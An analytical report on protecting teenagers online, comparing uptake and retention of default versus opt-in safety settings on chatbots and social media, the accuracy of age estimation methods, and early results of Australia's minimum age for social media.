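Such a trial would need far fewer participants to show that a default increases coverage than to show that it prevents harm. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, detecting a rise in coverage from 2% to 21% would take about 40 teenagers per group. Detecting whether the block reduced the share of teenagers who had a seriously harmful exchange from 4% to 3% would take about 5,300 per group. A chatbot company could recruit that many far more easily than a university could, but it would have an interest in the result. Outside researchers should therefore choose the outcome measures in advance and be free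 to publish whatever they find.

### From pensions to a motivated teenager

Pension defaults work largely because many people are willing to save but never get round to signing up. In one example White cites, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Many parents probably put off changing chatbot settings in the same way, so this evidence should apply fairly well to the settings that parents control. If OpenAI stopped training its models on teenagers' chats by default, for example, few parents would be likely to turn it back on.

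Age alone may not make much difference to how well defaults work. Mertens and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between adults and young people, but they compared all kinds of nudges, not just defaults, and most of the choices they studied were unlike a teenager's choice to keep chatting.

Organ donation is a weaker guide because people register once and may never think about it again, while a teenager who wants romantic roleplay meets the filter every time the chatbot refuses. Each refusal gives the teenager a reason to look for the setting, borrow an older sibling's account or try another chatbot. Defaults also have less effect when people distrust whoever set them, according to research that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite. A 16-year-old may see a filter as an obstacle set up by adults rather than as advice.

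Defaults had their largest effects in consumer studies, which are the closest match to chatbot use. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because people have weaker preferences about what they buy. A teenager attached to a romantic character has a strong preference, so a filter they can remove may achieve no more than TikTok's prompt did.

Any benefit may also end when the protection does. In the theoretical article *Emotion Beyond Bias*, Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) argue that changes to people's surroundings tend to lose their effect once withdrawn if the behaviour requires continuing self-control. A night-time block that ended when a heavy user turned 18 might leave them with no better habits than before.

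Default experiments reveal little about locked protections, because their participants were free to choose the other option.

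## How many people turn protections on or keep them

Company records and court documents fill part of that gap, because they cover real teenagers and include protections a teenager could not remove alone. On social media, few families turn on a tool they have to find themselves, with uptake often below 2% and seldom reaching 10%. Retention, the share of users placed under a protective default who stay under it, has usually been about 90% or more. Chatbot companies have disclosed much less.

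### Chatbots

OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta do not appear to have published the share of their teenage chatbot users who have a linked parent. Linking is optional on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, so outsiders cannot tell how many parents could receive a safety alert. Linking also does not guarantee an alert. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

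Character.AI's Parental Insights tool emails parents updates on how much their teenager uses the site and which characters they talk to most. Futurism pointed out that users themselves control whether the tool is on. Uptake therefore depends on teenagers agreeing to be monitored, and those with something to hide have the least reason to agree.

Meta lets parents see up to ten topics that their teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, this works only for parents who already supervise the teenager on Instagram or Messenger. The share of teenagers covered therefore cannot be higher than the share under supervision. Neither share is public. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told a court in August 2026 that he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share under supervision,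 according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

The closest public figure for how many people turn on a chatbot protection comes from Snapchat. Its parental tool, Family Center, lets parents block their teenagers from using My AI, the app's chatbot. In 2024, NBC News reported in *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* that less than 1% of Snapchat's users under 18 had a parent linked to their account, so the share whose parents had blocked My AI must also have been below 1%.

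To be useful, a disclosure from OpenAI would have to give the share of all active teenage users whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and the number of linked parents who have changed any setting. The count of teenage users should include an estimate of those with adult accounts. They have no teen account to link, so leaving them out would make uptake look higher than it is.

### Parental tools on social media

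The most precise counts come from technology companies' written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee after a January 2024 hearing. Spiegel (2024), in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*, answered for Snap, Snapchat's owner, and Citron (2024), in *Questions for the Record*, answered for Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. TikTok and Meta gave no detailed data, according to NBC News, and X had no parental tools.

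Social Media Today quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that gives a figure for parental supervision on Instagram. Internal documents shown to a jury in 2026 give figures for two Instagram tools that teenagers turn on themselves: Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, and Take a Break, which reminds people to stop scrolling.

| Tool | Who has to act | Basis of the figure | Uptake |
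|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat Family Center | Parent and teenager | About 400,000 linked teenagers; 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide | 0.7% |
| Discord Family Center | Parent and teenager | 15,500 linked under-18s; about 2.7 million monthly US users under 18 | At most 0.6% of US users |
| Instagram supervision | Parent and teenager | Unnamed sources, end of 2022 | Under 10% |
| Instagram Take a Break | Teenager | Internal documents, while the tool was opt-in | 1.8% |
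| Instagram Quiet Mode | Teenager | Internal documents, while the tool was opt-in | 8.7% |

The Snapchat figure depends heavily on the comparison group. The app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States at the time, so uptake there would have been 2% if every linked teenager had been American. *Senate Judiciary Committee Grills Big Tech CEOs on Failure to Protect Children*, from the American campaign group NCOSE, uses the 2% figure. But Spiegel did not say where the linked teenagers lived, so 2% is an upper limit for the United States. The 60 million covers only people who use Snapchat on an average day, so including occasional users would put the worldwide share below 0.7%.

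Spiegel also reported about 200,000 linked parents for the 400,000 teenagers, or two teenagers per parent, while Discord's ratio was almost one to one. Snapchat's linked parents may have more teenagers using the app, but the 400,000 may also include teenagers who linked once and later stopped.

NCOSE complained that some protections, such as filtering out sexually inappropriate content, were available only to teenagers with a linked adult. Spiegel described in his answers default settings that limit what all teenagers see, so those without a linked adult still had some protection. But any filter that requires a link reaches only the 2% or fewer of teenagers who have one.

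Some of these tools were new. Discord had launched Family Center only the previous summer, and families may need more time to hear of it. Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (May 2026) that the number of American teenagers under supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year. How much this growth matters depends on the starting point. Doubling from 2% would leave 96% of teenagers unsupervised, while doubling from 10% would leave 80%.

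The model of harmful exchanges is based on the assumption that 2% of at-risk users would have an opt-in protection turned on. That looks realistic for tools that require a parent to link accounts, and even high for Snapchat and Discord. It would be too low for Quiet Mode, which teenagers can turn on on their own. But the companies reported average uptake only for all teenagers, not separately for those at high risk, so the figures don't show whether the people who most need a protection are more or less likely to turn it on.

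### Instagram's break reminder

Take a Break, a reminder tool Instagram introduced in 2021, has the best-documented history of any opt-in protection for teenagers, because several American states sued Meta and put its internal figures before a jury in Oakland, California. On 7 December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to Congress about social media and young people, he wrote in a company blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

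He did not mention how few had set them. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers were using the feature at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri agreed in court that parents had no way of knowing this at the time and that Meta had never disclosed it. Both numbers can be true, since out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 would have used the reminder and about 16 of them would have kept it.

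People who look for a tool usually want it, and most of them keep it, but their behaviour is a poor guide to what everyone else would do if the tool came switched on. Retention among people who chose a tool also differs from retention under a default, though Meta mixed the two in its answers to the Senate. When senators asked how many people used its parental supervision tools, Meta (2024) gave no number and replied that over 90% of the American families who chose supervision still had it after 30 days. When they asked how many teenagers had changed their default settings, Meta replied that a large majority kept them. Its first example was of two tools that were not defaults at the time: 80% of teenagers who adopted Take a Break, and 70% of those who adopted Quiet Mode, were still using it after 30 days.

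Most teenagers who turned the reminder on seem not to have obeyed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports figures from the team of George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist whose job was to measure this. The team found that below 0.165% of teenagers turned the reminder on and actually took the ten-minute break. That is roughly one in eleven of the 1.8% who used the feature, though the two figures may come from different dates. If that ratio held for everyone, a default reminder would get about 9% of teenagers to take a break. The share would probably be lower, because teenagers who had never asked for a reminder would be more inclined to dismiss it.

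Volichenko's team argued for turning the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. Managers refused because, he said, "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). These metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products. Volichenko testified that leadership also declined to make Quiet Mode a default for younger teenagers, and that few people found it because it was buried in the app. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they were not on by default.

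Meta evidently expected the default to change behaviour, because it feared for its metrics. TikTok's default prompt, however, barely reduced teenagers' use. Volichenko was describing what people at Meta feared would happen, which is weaker evidence than TikTok's test. A default that silences notifications all night may also change behaviour more than a message that a teenager can dismiss in a second.

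In late 2024 Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers. Mosseri told the court that this made the early uptake figures "entirely moot" and that usage had since improved significantly. The states' lawyer replied that Meta made the change only after they had sued. The court never decided who was right, because Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $16.8 billion that also requires new child-safety measures (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The lack of a verdict does little to weaken the uptake figures, which come from Meta's own documents and staff. It weakens the testimony about motives more, because that comes largely from former employees who were critical of the company.

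### Britain's broadband filters

Britain tried both a forced choice and an automatic default for household internet filters. In 2013 the government pressed the four largest broadband providers to offer filters that block pornography and other adult material on every device using the home connection. New customers had to choose whether to turn the filter on while setting up their service, and "on" was already ticked, so a customer who simply clicked through would get the filter.

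Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in 2014 that only 4% to 8% of new customers at BT, Sky and Virgin Media had taken the content filter, compared with 36% at TalkTalk. TalkTalk had offered and advertised a filter for longer than the others, which may have attracted families who wanted one.

Sky then switched the filter on automatically for customers who had never made a choice, but let them turn it off. The company said about two thirds of them kept it on.

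At the three providers with low uptake, more than nine in ten customers must have rejected an option that was already selected for them. Many broadband customers did not want a filter on their own browsing, and the preselection had little effect once a screen made them think about it. By contrast, a forced choice worked almost as well as a default in the organ donation experiment that White describes, probably because few participants objected to donating. Teenagers facing a forced choice at sign-up could respond more like the broadband customers, since they would be deciding whether to restrict themselves.

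Sky's jump from 8% to about two thirds may not be due entirely to the switch from a forced choice to a default, because the two groups of customers were different. The 8% figure comes from new customers who had just answered a question about the filter, while the later figure comes from people who had never answered it. Someone who ignores a question about a filter is also likely to ignore the filter. Others may never have noticed that it was on because they never tried to open a blocked site.

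The larger problem is that overall uptake doesn't show how many families use the filter, because most British households have no children at home. Suppose 30% of a provider's customers have children. If only those families took the filter, an overall uptake of 8% would mean that 27% of families had it. If some childless households took it too, the share of families with it would be lower.

By the same arithmetic, Sky's retention figure is nearly useless as a measure of how many children were protected. A third of the customers turned the filter off, and with families making up 30% of customers, that third could have included every family or none.

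The figure is more informative about adults. Even if every family kept the filter, about half of the childless households must also have kept it to reach the two-thirds total (0.67 − 0.30 = 0.37, and 0.37 ÷ 0.70 = 0.53). This suggests that many adults would also keep chatbot protections that were on by default for everyone, if the protections seldom got in their way. A chatbot filter might get in the way more often, because it can interrupt an ordinary conversation about sex, illness or a violent novel.

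People may keep a filter on even if it doesn't help, so high uptake isn't a success in itself. *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017) compared British adolescents whose parents did and did not use filters at home, and found no convincing evidence that those with filters had fewer upsetting experiences online. The study was a survey, not an experiment, so parents may have installed filters because their children had already run into trouble, which would hide a benefit. A home filter also stops working when a teenager switches to mobile data.

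### Instagram Teen Accounts

Instagram began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts in 2024. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the American children's advocacy group Fairplay and its partners, lists the main defaults that Meta advertises: private accounts, a requirement that teenagers approve new followers, and the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content. Meta has reported that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds kept these protections.

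Teenagers under 16 cannot loosen the settings without a parent's permission. A 14-year-old who wants a public account has to ask a parent, and the parent has to agree and set up supervision. The 3% who left had completed all of these steps. The 97% who stayed include teenagers who liked the settings or never noticed them, as well as those who wanted to leave but were refused or preferred not to ask. The figure suggests that few parents undo a locked default, which is encouraging for anyone designing one, but it is much weaker evidence that teenagers accept the protections. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could change most of the settings themselves when Teen Accounts launched, would have been a better test of acceptance.

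An older figure comes closer to measuring how many teenagers keep a protection they are free to turn off. Before Teen Accounts existed, Instagram already put teenagers on the "less" setting of its Sensitive Content Control, which makes potentially sensitive posts harder to come across in search and recommendations. Meta told the Senate in April 2024 that 99% of these teenagers were still on that setting a year later. At that time, Instagram asked for a parent's approval to change the setting only if the teenager was under 16 and had a supervising parent. Supervision was uncommon, so most of the 99% could have changed the setting without approval.

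Discord's answers show a similar but weaker pattern. About 278,000 of its American users under 18, roughly 10% of its monthly users in that age group, changed a default privacy setting in 2023. Still, about 18 times as many teenagers changed a default as had a linked parent. Discord's figure does not distinguish teenagers who loosened a setting from those who tightened one, and it excludes the sensitive-content filter, which teenagers cannot turn off. Snap told the Senate that it had no data on how many teenagers changed their defaults.

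Both sets of figures support the idea that teenagers, like pension savers, mostly keep the defaults a company gives them. But these settings cause little inconvenience. Teenagers on Instagram cannot see the posts that the "less" setting hides, so nothing prompts them to look for the setting, whereas a chatbot's refusals repeatedly remind users of its filter. Retention of a chatbot filter that teenagers could remove is therefore likely to be below 99%.

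The 97% also covers only teenagers whom Instagram identifies as 13 to 15 years old. If the service treated one in ten teenagers of that age as an adult, the protections would reach about 87% of the age group (0.90 × 0.97).

Protections may not work even when they are on. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, campaign groups, the former Meta executive Arturo Béjar, and researchers from New York University and Northeastern University tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools. According to Overturned's summary, *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*, only 8 (17%) worked as described, and nearly two thirds were broken, ineffective or discontinued.

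Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" in a statement that TribLive quotes. It said that teenagers placed under the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Meta is better placed than anyone to measure these effects, but the statement did not say how large they were. When young testers working with another group reported unsuitable posts on Teen Accounts, Meta told the Star Tribune that the testers were biased and had flagged only 61 items, less than 0.3% of what it estimated they would have seen. At a rate of 0.3%, a teenager who scrolls past 300 posts a day would still see almost one unsuitable post a day.

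The report also has limits. Its partners included campaigners who wanted tougher laws, and Béjar later testified against Meta in the Oakland trial. Counting tools gives a minor setting the same weight as a major one, so the 17% figure could understate or overstate how well teenagers are protected, depending on whether the 8 tools that worked included private accounts and message limits.

For these reasons, 17% is not a suitable figure for a default's effectiveness in the model. The model can still show how ineffective a default would have to be before an opt-in tool did better. With 97% coverage, a default that stopped 1.7% of harmful exchanges would match an opt-in tool that stopped 80% of them but reached 2% of at-risk users. A default could be that weak, as TikTok's prompt suggests, but a company that found this would do more good by fixing the default than by asking families to turn on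 something else.

### Why surveys and platform counts differ

Surveys tend to show far more parents using controls than platform figures do. Both can be accurate, because surveys usually count any control on any device. A parent who only limits screen time through the phone's own settings is counted in the survey but not in Snapchat's or Discord's figures. A platform's figure therefore understates how many teenagers have some kind of supervision. It is still the right figure for judging that platform's own tool, since a phone's time limit cannot alert a parent to what a teenager told a chatbot.

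Surveys tend to overstate how many parents use controls. Parents know which answer sounds responsible, and some will count a control they set up years ago on a device the child no longer uses. Others may count looking through a child's phone now and then. Platform records of linked accounts are less affected by this bias, but they count accounts instead of people. A teenager with one linked account and one secret account is recorded as supervised on the first and as unsupervised, or as an adult, on the second.

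Companies can also report either a count or a percentage, whichever sounds better. In its reply to *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, Meta referred to "millions of parents and teens" using its safety tools. On a service as large as Instagram, millions of people can still be a small share of users.

Some parents do not know that their teenager uses chatbots, so they do not know that there is anything to control. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots, but only about half of parents think that their teenager does. If all of those parents are right, about 78% of the teenagers who use chatbots have a parent who knows (0.50 ÷ 0.64). The share is lower if some of those parents are wrong.

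That 78% is the upper limit on uptake of any protection a parent has to turn on, and the Snapchat and Discord counts are far below it. Telling parents that their children use chatbots would raise the limit, but most of the shortfall must have other causes. Many parents who already know have probably never heard of the controls, or have heard of them but put off setting them up. In other families, the teenager may have refused a parent's request to link accounts.

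## How accurately age checks separate minors from adults

A default assigned by age protects only the minors whom the service identifies as minors. A service can read a birth date from a record, or estimate age from a face or from how someone uses an account. Estimates separate most 13-year-olds from 40-year-olds, but they often confuse 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. A service that relies on estimates must either miss many older teenagers or restrict many young adults.

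### How each method works

| Method | Steps | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types a birth date or ticks a box | What the user claims |
| Document check | The user photographs an ID and usually takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the faces | The age on the document and, with a selfie, that the user resembles its owner |
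| Facial age estimation | The user takes a live selfie. A model trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age, and the service compares the estimate with a cut-off | That the user looks older than the cut-off |
| Age prediction | A model looks for patterns in the account's activity and scores how likely its owner is to be a minor | That the account looks like an adult's |
| Signal from an operating system or app store | Someone enters an age when setting up the device or store account. The app then asks for the user's age range | Whatever the device maker or store checked, which may be nothing |
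| Cryptographic proof | A trusted issuer checks the user's age once and puts a signed credential on their phone. The phone later proves that the credential belongs to someone over 18, without revealing a name or birth date | That the issuer accepted the credential's owner as an adult |

Document checks and cryptographic proofs that rely on a recorded birth date can distinguish someone one day short of 18 from someone who has just turned 18. They can still fail, for example when someone borrows an ID or when an adult doesn't have one.

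A cryptographic proof shows that a phone holds a valid credential, but doesn't identify the person using the phone. One Click Group, a company in Australia's government-funded trial of age checks, uses facial recognition to tie the proof to its owner, according to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*.

An age signal from a device can be more accurate than a sign-up form if a parent set up the child's phone with the correct birth date. But if the child borrows the parent's tablet, the signal gives the parent's age.

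### Error rates and buffer ages

Three measures describe how well an age estimate works:

- **Mean absolute error** is the average gap in years between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low.
- **Missed-minor rate** is the number of minors treated as adults divided by the number of all minors.
- **Wrongly-restricted-adult rate** is the number of adults treated as minors divided by the number of all adults.

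Estimates of 14 and 20 for a 17-year-old are both wrong by three years, but only the estimate of 20 misclassifies the teenager as an adult. A low mean absolute error therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate of minors misclassified as adults.

Most of the mistakes involve people close to 18. Suppose a program's estimates are right on average and spread around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. Its mean absolute error would be about 2.4 years, and it would treat these shares of people as adults:

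| True age | Treated as adults if the estimate must be 18 | Treated as adults if the estimate must be 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 15½ | 20% | 0.1% |
| 17½ | 43% | 0.6% |
| 18½ | 57% | 1.5% |
| 21½ | 88% | 12% |
| 25½ | 99% | 57% |
| 30½ | Almost 100% | 97% |

With a cut-off of 18, an age check that overestimates by six months will pass a 17½-year-old, but it would have to overestimate by four and a half years to pass a 13½-year-old. Small errors are much more common than large ones, so the 17½-year-old is more likely to be mistaken for an adult.

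A buffer age is a cut-off set above the legal limit to allow for such errors. Raising the cut-off to 25 stops nearly all the minors in this example, but also almost everyone aged 18½ and most people aged 21½. These adults must prove their age in another way, usually with an ID, or stay restricted.

### NIST's tests of facial age estimation

Tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggest that the bell curve underestimates how often large errors occur. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested age estimation programs on about 11 million official photographs of people whose ages NIST knew. Its August 2025 update covers 33 programs. The figures below come from about 1.05 million photographs of 800,000 people, taken at American immigration offices (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*).

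| Program | 14-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults stopped at 25 | Adults stopped at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14% | 19% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9% | 15% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu 001 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 5% | 11% |

At a cut-off of 25, Idemia's program missed the smallest share of 17-year-olds and Hangzhuo AIlu's missed the largest. Yoti's program at a cut-off of 28 missed the same share as Idemia's at 25 and stopped only slightly more adults. Much of the difference between these two programs at 25 therefore comes from Yoti's higher estimates, which a higher cut-off can correct. A rule that only requires "an estimate of 25" would give very different protection depending on the program.

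The adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so people aged 18 to 24 count for only 13% of the total. A cut-off of 25 stops most of them. If they made up 30% of a chatbot's adult users, the service would have to ask roughly 30% of its adults for other proof.

NIST's results also show why buyers should not choose a program by its mean absolute error alone. Programs from Cognitec and the Czech Technical University both had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for people aged 18 to 24, but at a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's passed 2.7% of 17-year-olds and the university's passed 6.4%.

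Girls are more likely than boys to pass as adults. Of the 33 programs, 30 passed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys of the same age when the cut-off age was 25. Yoti's newest program in the update passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity and does not measure skin tone. The differences in accuracy between regions can be large. In Hanaoka's April 2025 comparison, a program from Innovatrics had the lowest average error. At a cut-off of 25, it wrongly passed about 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as old enough, and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. An age-assigned default that relied on this program would leave far more of those girls than those boys without protection.

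Newer programs have narrowed some of these gaps. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported in February 2026 that ROC's program had the lowest average errors yet for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. In May, Dermalog had the lowest missed-minor rate at a cut-off of 25, at 1.7% (plus or minus 1 point), according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Dermalog's previous program passed 15% of 17-year-olds in the August 2025 update, but the two figures may cover different ages, so they do not show exactly how much Dermalog improved.

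Age estimates may be less accurate for chatbot users than for people photographed at an immigration office, where the lighting and background are uniform. When NIST used webcam photographs from border crossings, the average error of Yoti's newest program for people aged 18 to 24 rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. The error could be larger still for a teenager taking a selfie in a dark bedroom.

The same face can produce very different age estimates. NIST filmed one of its researchers for 60 seconds, and the estimates changed when he talked, smiled, frowned or took off his glasses. If a service allows several attempts, a 17-year-old who fails once may pass with another expression.

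Repeated photographs do not correct every error, because some people consistently look older than they are. NIST also tested the programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily for years. Their average errors ranged from 3 to 11 years, and they mostly overestimated his age. A teenager whose age they similarly overestimated could pass repeatedly.

### Australia's trial

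Australia's age assurance trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The trial's volume on age estimation, *Part D* (2025), reports about 28,000 facial tests, mostly on school students. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, which seems small enough to distinguish a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old.

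The results at a limit of 16 were much worse. Together, six providers' systems accepted 25% of children under 13, 59% of 14-year-olds and 73% of 15-year-olds as 16 or over. They wrongly rejected 14% of 16-year-olds. The systems must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, because fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed if the estimates had been too low as often as they were too high. These figures exclude two providers because they performed consistently badly at this limit.

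The Age Assurance Technology Trial nevertheless concluded that services can use age estimation effectively. It argued against expecting estimates to enforce an exact age without a buffer, and suggested that a service with a minimum age of 16 should require an estimated age of at least 19. That would stop more 15-year-olds, but also many 16-year-olds who are old enough to use the service.

*Part D* has no equivalent table for an age limit of 18, the limit that matters most for ChatGPT's teen mode. It reports only that, on average, very few minors passed as adults once the cut-off reached 21 or 22. NIST's results are less reassuring. In August 2025, the best program it tested still passed about one in fifty 17-year-olds with the cut-off set at 25. NIST also tested far more faces, so its figures are a safer basis for choosing a cut-off.

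Unlike NIST, the trial did group people by skin tone:

| Skin type (1 is lightest) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2.55 years |
| 3–4 | 2.60 years |
| 5–6 | 3.01 years |

The average error for the darkest-skinned group was 11% above the average of the three groups and 18% above that of the lightest-skinned group. The trial treated differences of up to 25% above the three-group average as acceptable, so it found no significant evidence of unfairness. But an average error does not show how many darker-skinned minors passed as adults, and *Part D* also reports more false passes among people with darker skin.

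Outsiders have also challenged the finding. The Guardian's analysis of the trial data found lower accuracy for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial had acknowledged that its samples were too small to test some subgroups adequately. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* says that the chair of a digital rights group resigned from the trial's advisory board shortly before the final report over concerns about the preliminary findings. The group had accused the trial of making claims that its own evidence contradicted.

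### OpenAI's age prediction

ChatGPT predicts users' ages rather than asking every user for a selfie. According to OpenAI, the prediction is based on signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active and the age they stated. It can change as the account builds up more history. If a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teen mode, OpenAI emails the user and invites them to verify their age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it.

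These signals are only loosely related to age. Questions about algebra homework might come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher, and a night-shift nurse and a sleepless teenager may both chat at 3 a.m. A model can predict age better by combining many weak signals than by using any one alone, but a new account provides few of them. Common Sense Media's testers found that even a direct statement of age may not be enough.

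OpenAI's policy of using the under-18 version when in doubt works like a buffer age. If the model gives an account a 30% chance of belonging to a minor, a service that restricts accounts above 20% would give that user the under-18 version, but one that restricts only accounts above 50% would not. How much the policy protects minors therefore depends on the threshold OpenAI uses. Its announcements and help page do not include this threshold or any error rates, though OpenAI acknowledges that the system "is not perfect".

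The best-known error rate comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing that report, says OpenAI's system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same figure but also takes it from the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation. This miss rate corresponds to the 88% coverage in the model of harmful exchanges.

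The 12% miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing whom OpenAI tested. To calculate a miss rate, a company needs accounts whose owners' true ages it knows. Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up are the easiest to include, but they may behave differently from those who lied. If OpenAI tested mainly teenagers who gave their real age, the miss rate among those who lied could be well above 12%. The system may also have improved since then, as OpenAI says it is refining the model.

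The 12% figure also doesn't separate the missed minors by age. A 17-year-old missed a month before their 18th birthday loses little protection, because they would soon get the adult version anyway, but a 13-year-old could spend years without the safeguards.

The reports give no matching figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults whom the system had placed in teen mode. Some worried about giving up privacy to get out. Complaints like these show that the system misclassifies some adults, but not how often.

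### What the errors mean for a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, 100 million of them minors. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the age check mistook 12% of minors for adults, 12 million minors would get the adult version and the other 88 million would get the teen mode.

Now suppose the system also misclassifies 5% of adults as minors, a rate that is assumed here and doesn't come from OpenAI. It would restrict 45 million of the 900 million adults, along with the 88 million minors it correctly identified. About a third of the 133 million people in the teen mode would then be adults. The share is this high despite the low error rate because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

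The company can change these numbers by moving the cut-off. The table assumes that the model's scores for minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a cut-off that misses 12% of minors also misclassifies 5% of adults as minors.

| Missed-minor rate | Minors in the adult version | Wrongly-restricted-adult rate | Adults restricted | Minors as a share of restricted users |
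|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 million | 2.4% | 22 million | 79% |
| 12% | 12 million | 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 5% | 5 million | 12% | 108 million | 47% |
| 2% | 2 million | 22% | 200 million | 33% |

As age checks miss fewer minors, they restrict more adults for each extra minor protected. Lowering the miss rate from 20% to 12% restricts about 3 more adults per extra minor protected. Going from 12% to 5% restricts 9, and going from 5% to 2% restricts about 31. At a 2% miss rate, two thirds of the people in the teen mode would be adults.

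Whether 200 million is too many adults to restrict depends partly on how hard it is for them to leave the restricted mode. The company might accept the strict cut-off if they could all leave with one quick selfie, but selfie checks also make mistakes, especially with people who look young. A 19-year-old restricted by the prediction model is also likely to fail a facial check with a buffer age of 25, and would then have to show ID.

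Minors can try the selfie check too. Persona, which runs it for OpenAI, took part in the Australian trial, where its average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across groups. If a tenth of the 88 million restricted minors tried such a check and it passed 5% of them, another 440,000 would reach the adult version. The age prediction had already missed 12 million, so in this example the company would gain more from better predictions than from a stricter selfie check.

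It could also stop predicting age and treat everyone as a minor until they prove they are adults, as Common Sense Media proposes. Even if all 100 million minors tried the selfie check and 5% passed, only 5 million would get the adult version, fewer than half as many as under prediction. But all 900 million adults would then have to show their face or an ID, or stay in the teen mode.

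## What happens when age checks are put into use

An accurate age check protects users only if the service asks them to take it. Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and the most common reason children gave for still having one was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. By March 2026, they had blocked more than 300,000 others, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media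 age ban*. Meta alone barred 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

These totals count accounts, not children. Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so the 4.7 million probably include several accounts for many children, as well as inactive accounts.

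eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a survey of the same 803 children before the law took effect and about three months afterwards, which gives a better idea of what changed.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
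| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Had used social media without their parent knowing (share of those who had used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account at the start still had at least one. Of all the children surveyed, 13% had lost every account, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only 3% of the children had lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms.

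Other surveys had similar results. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, polled 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15, and about two thirds of those who had used social media before the ban still had an account, according to Newswav. In a May 2026 YouGov poll commissioned by a television programme, 85% of 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 said they used social media daily, according to Biometric Update's *Survey shows social media firms ignoring Australia’s minimum age law*.

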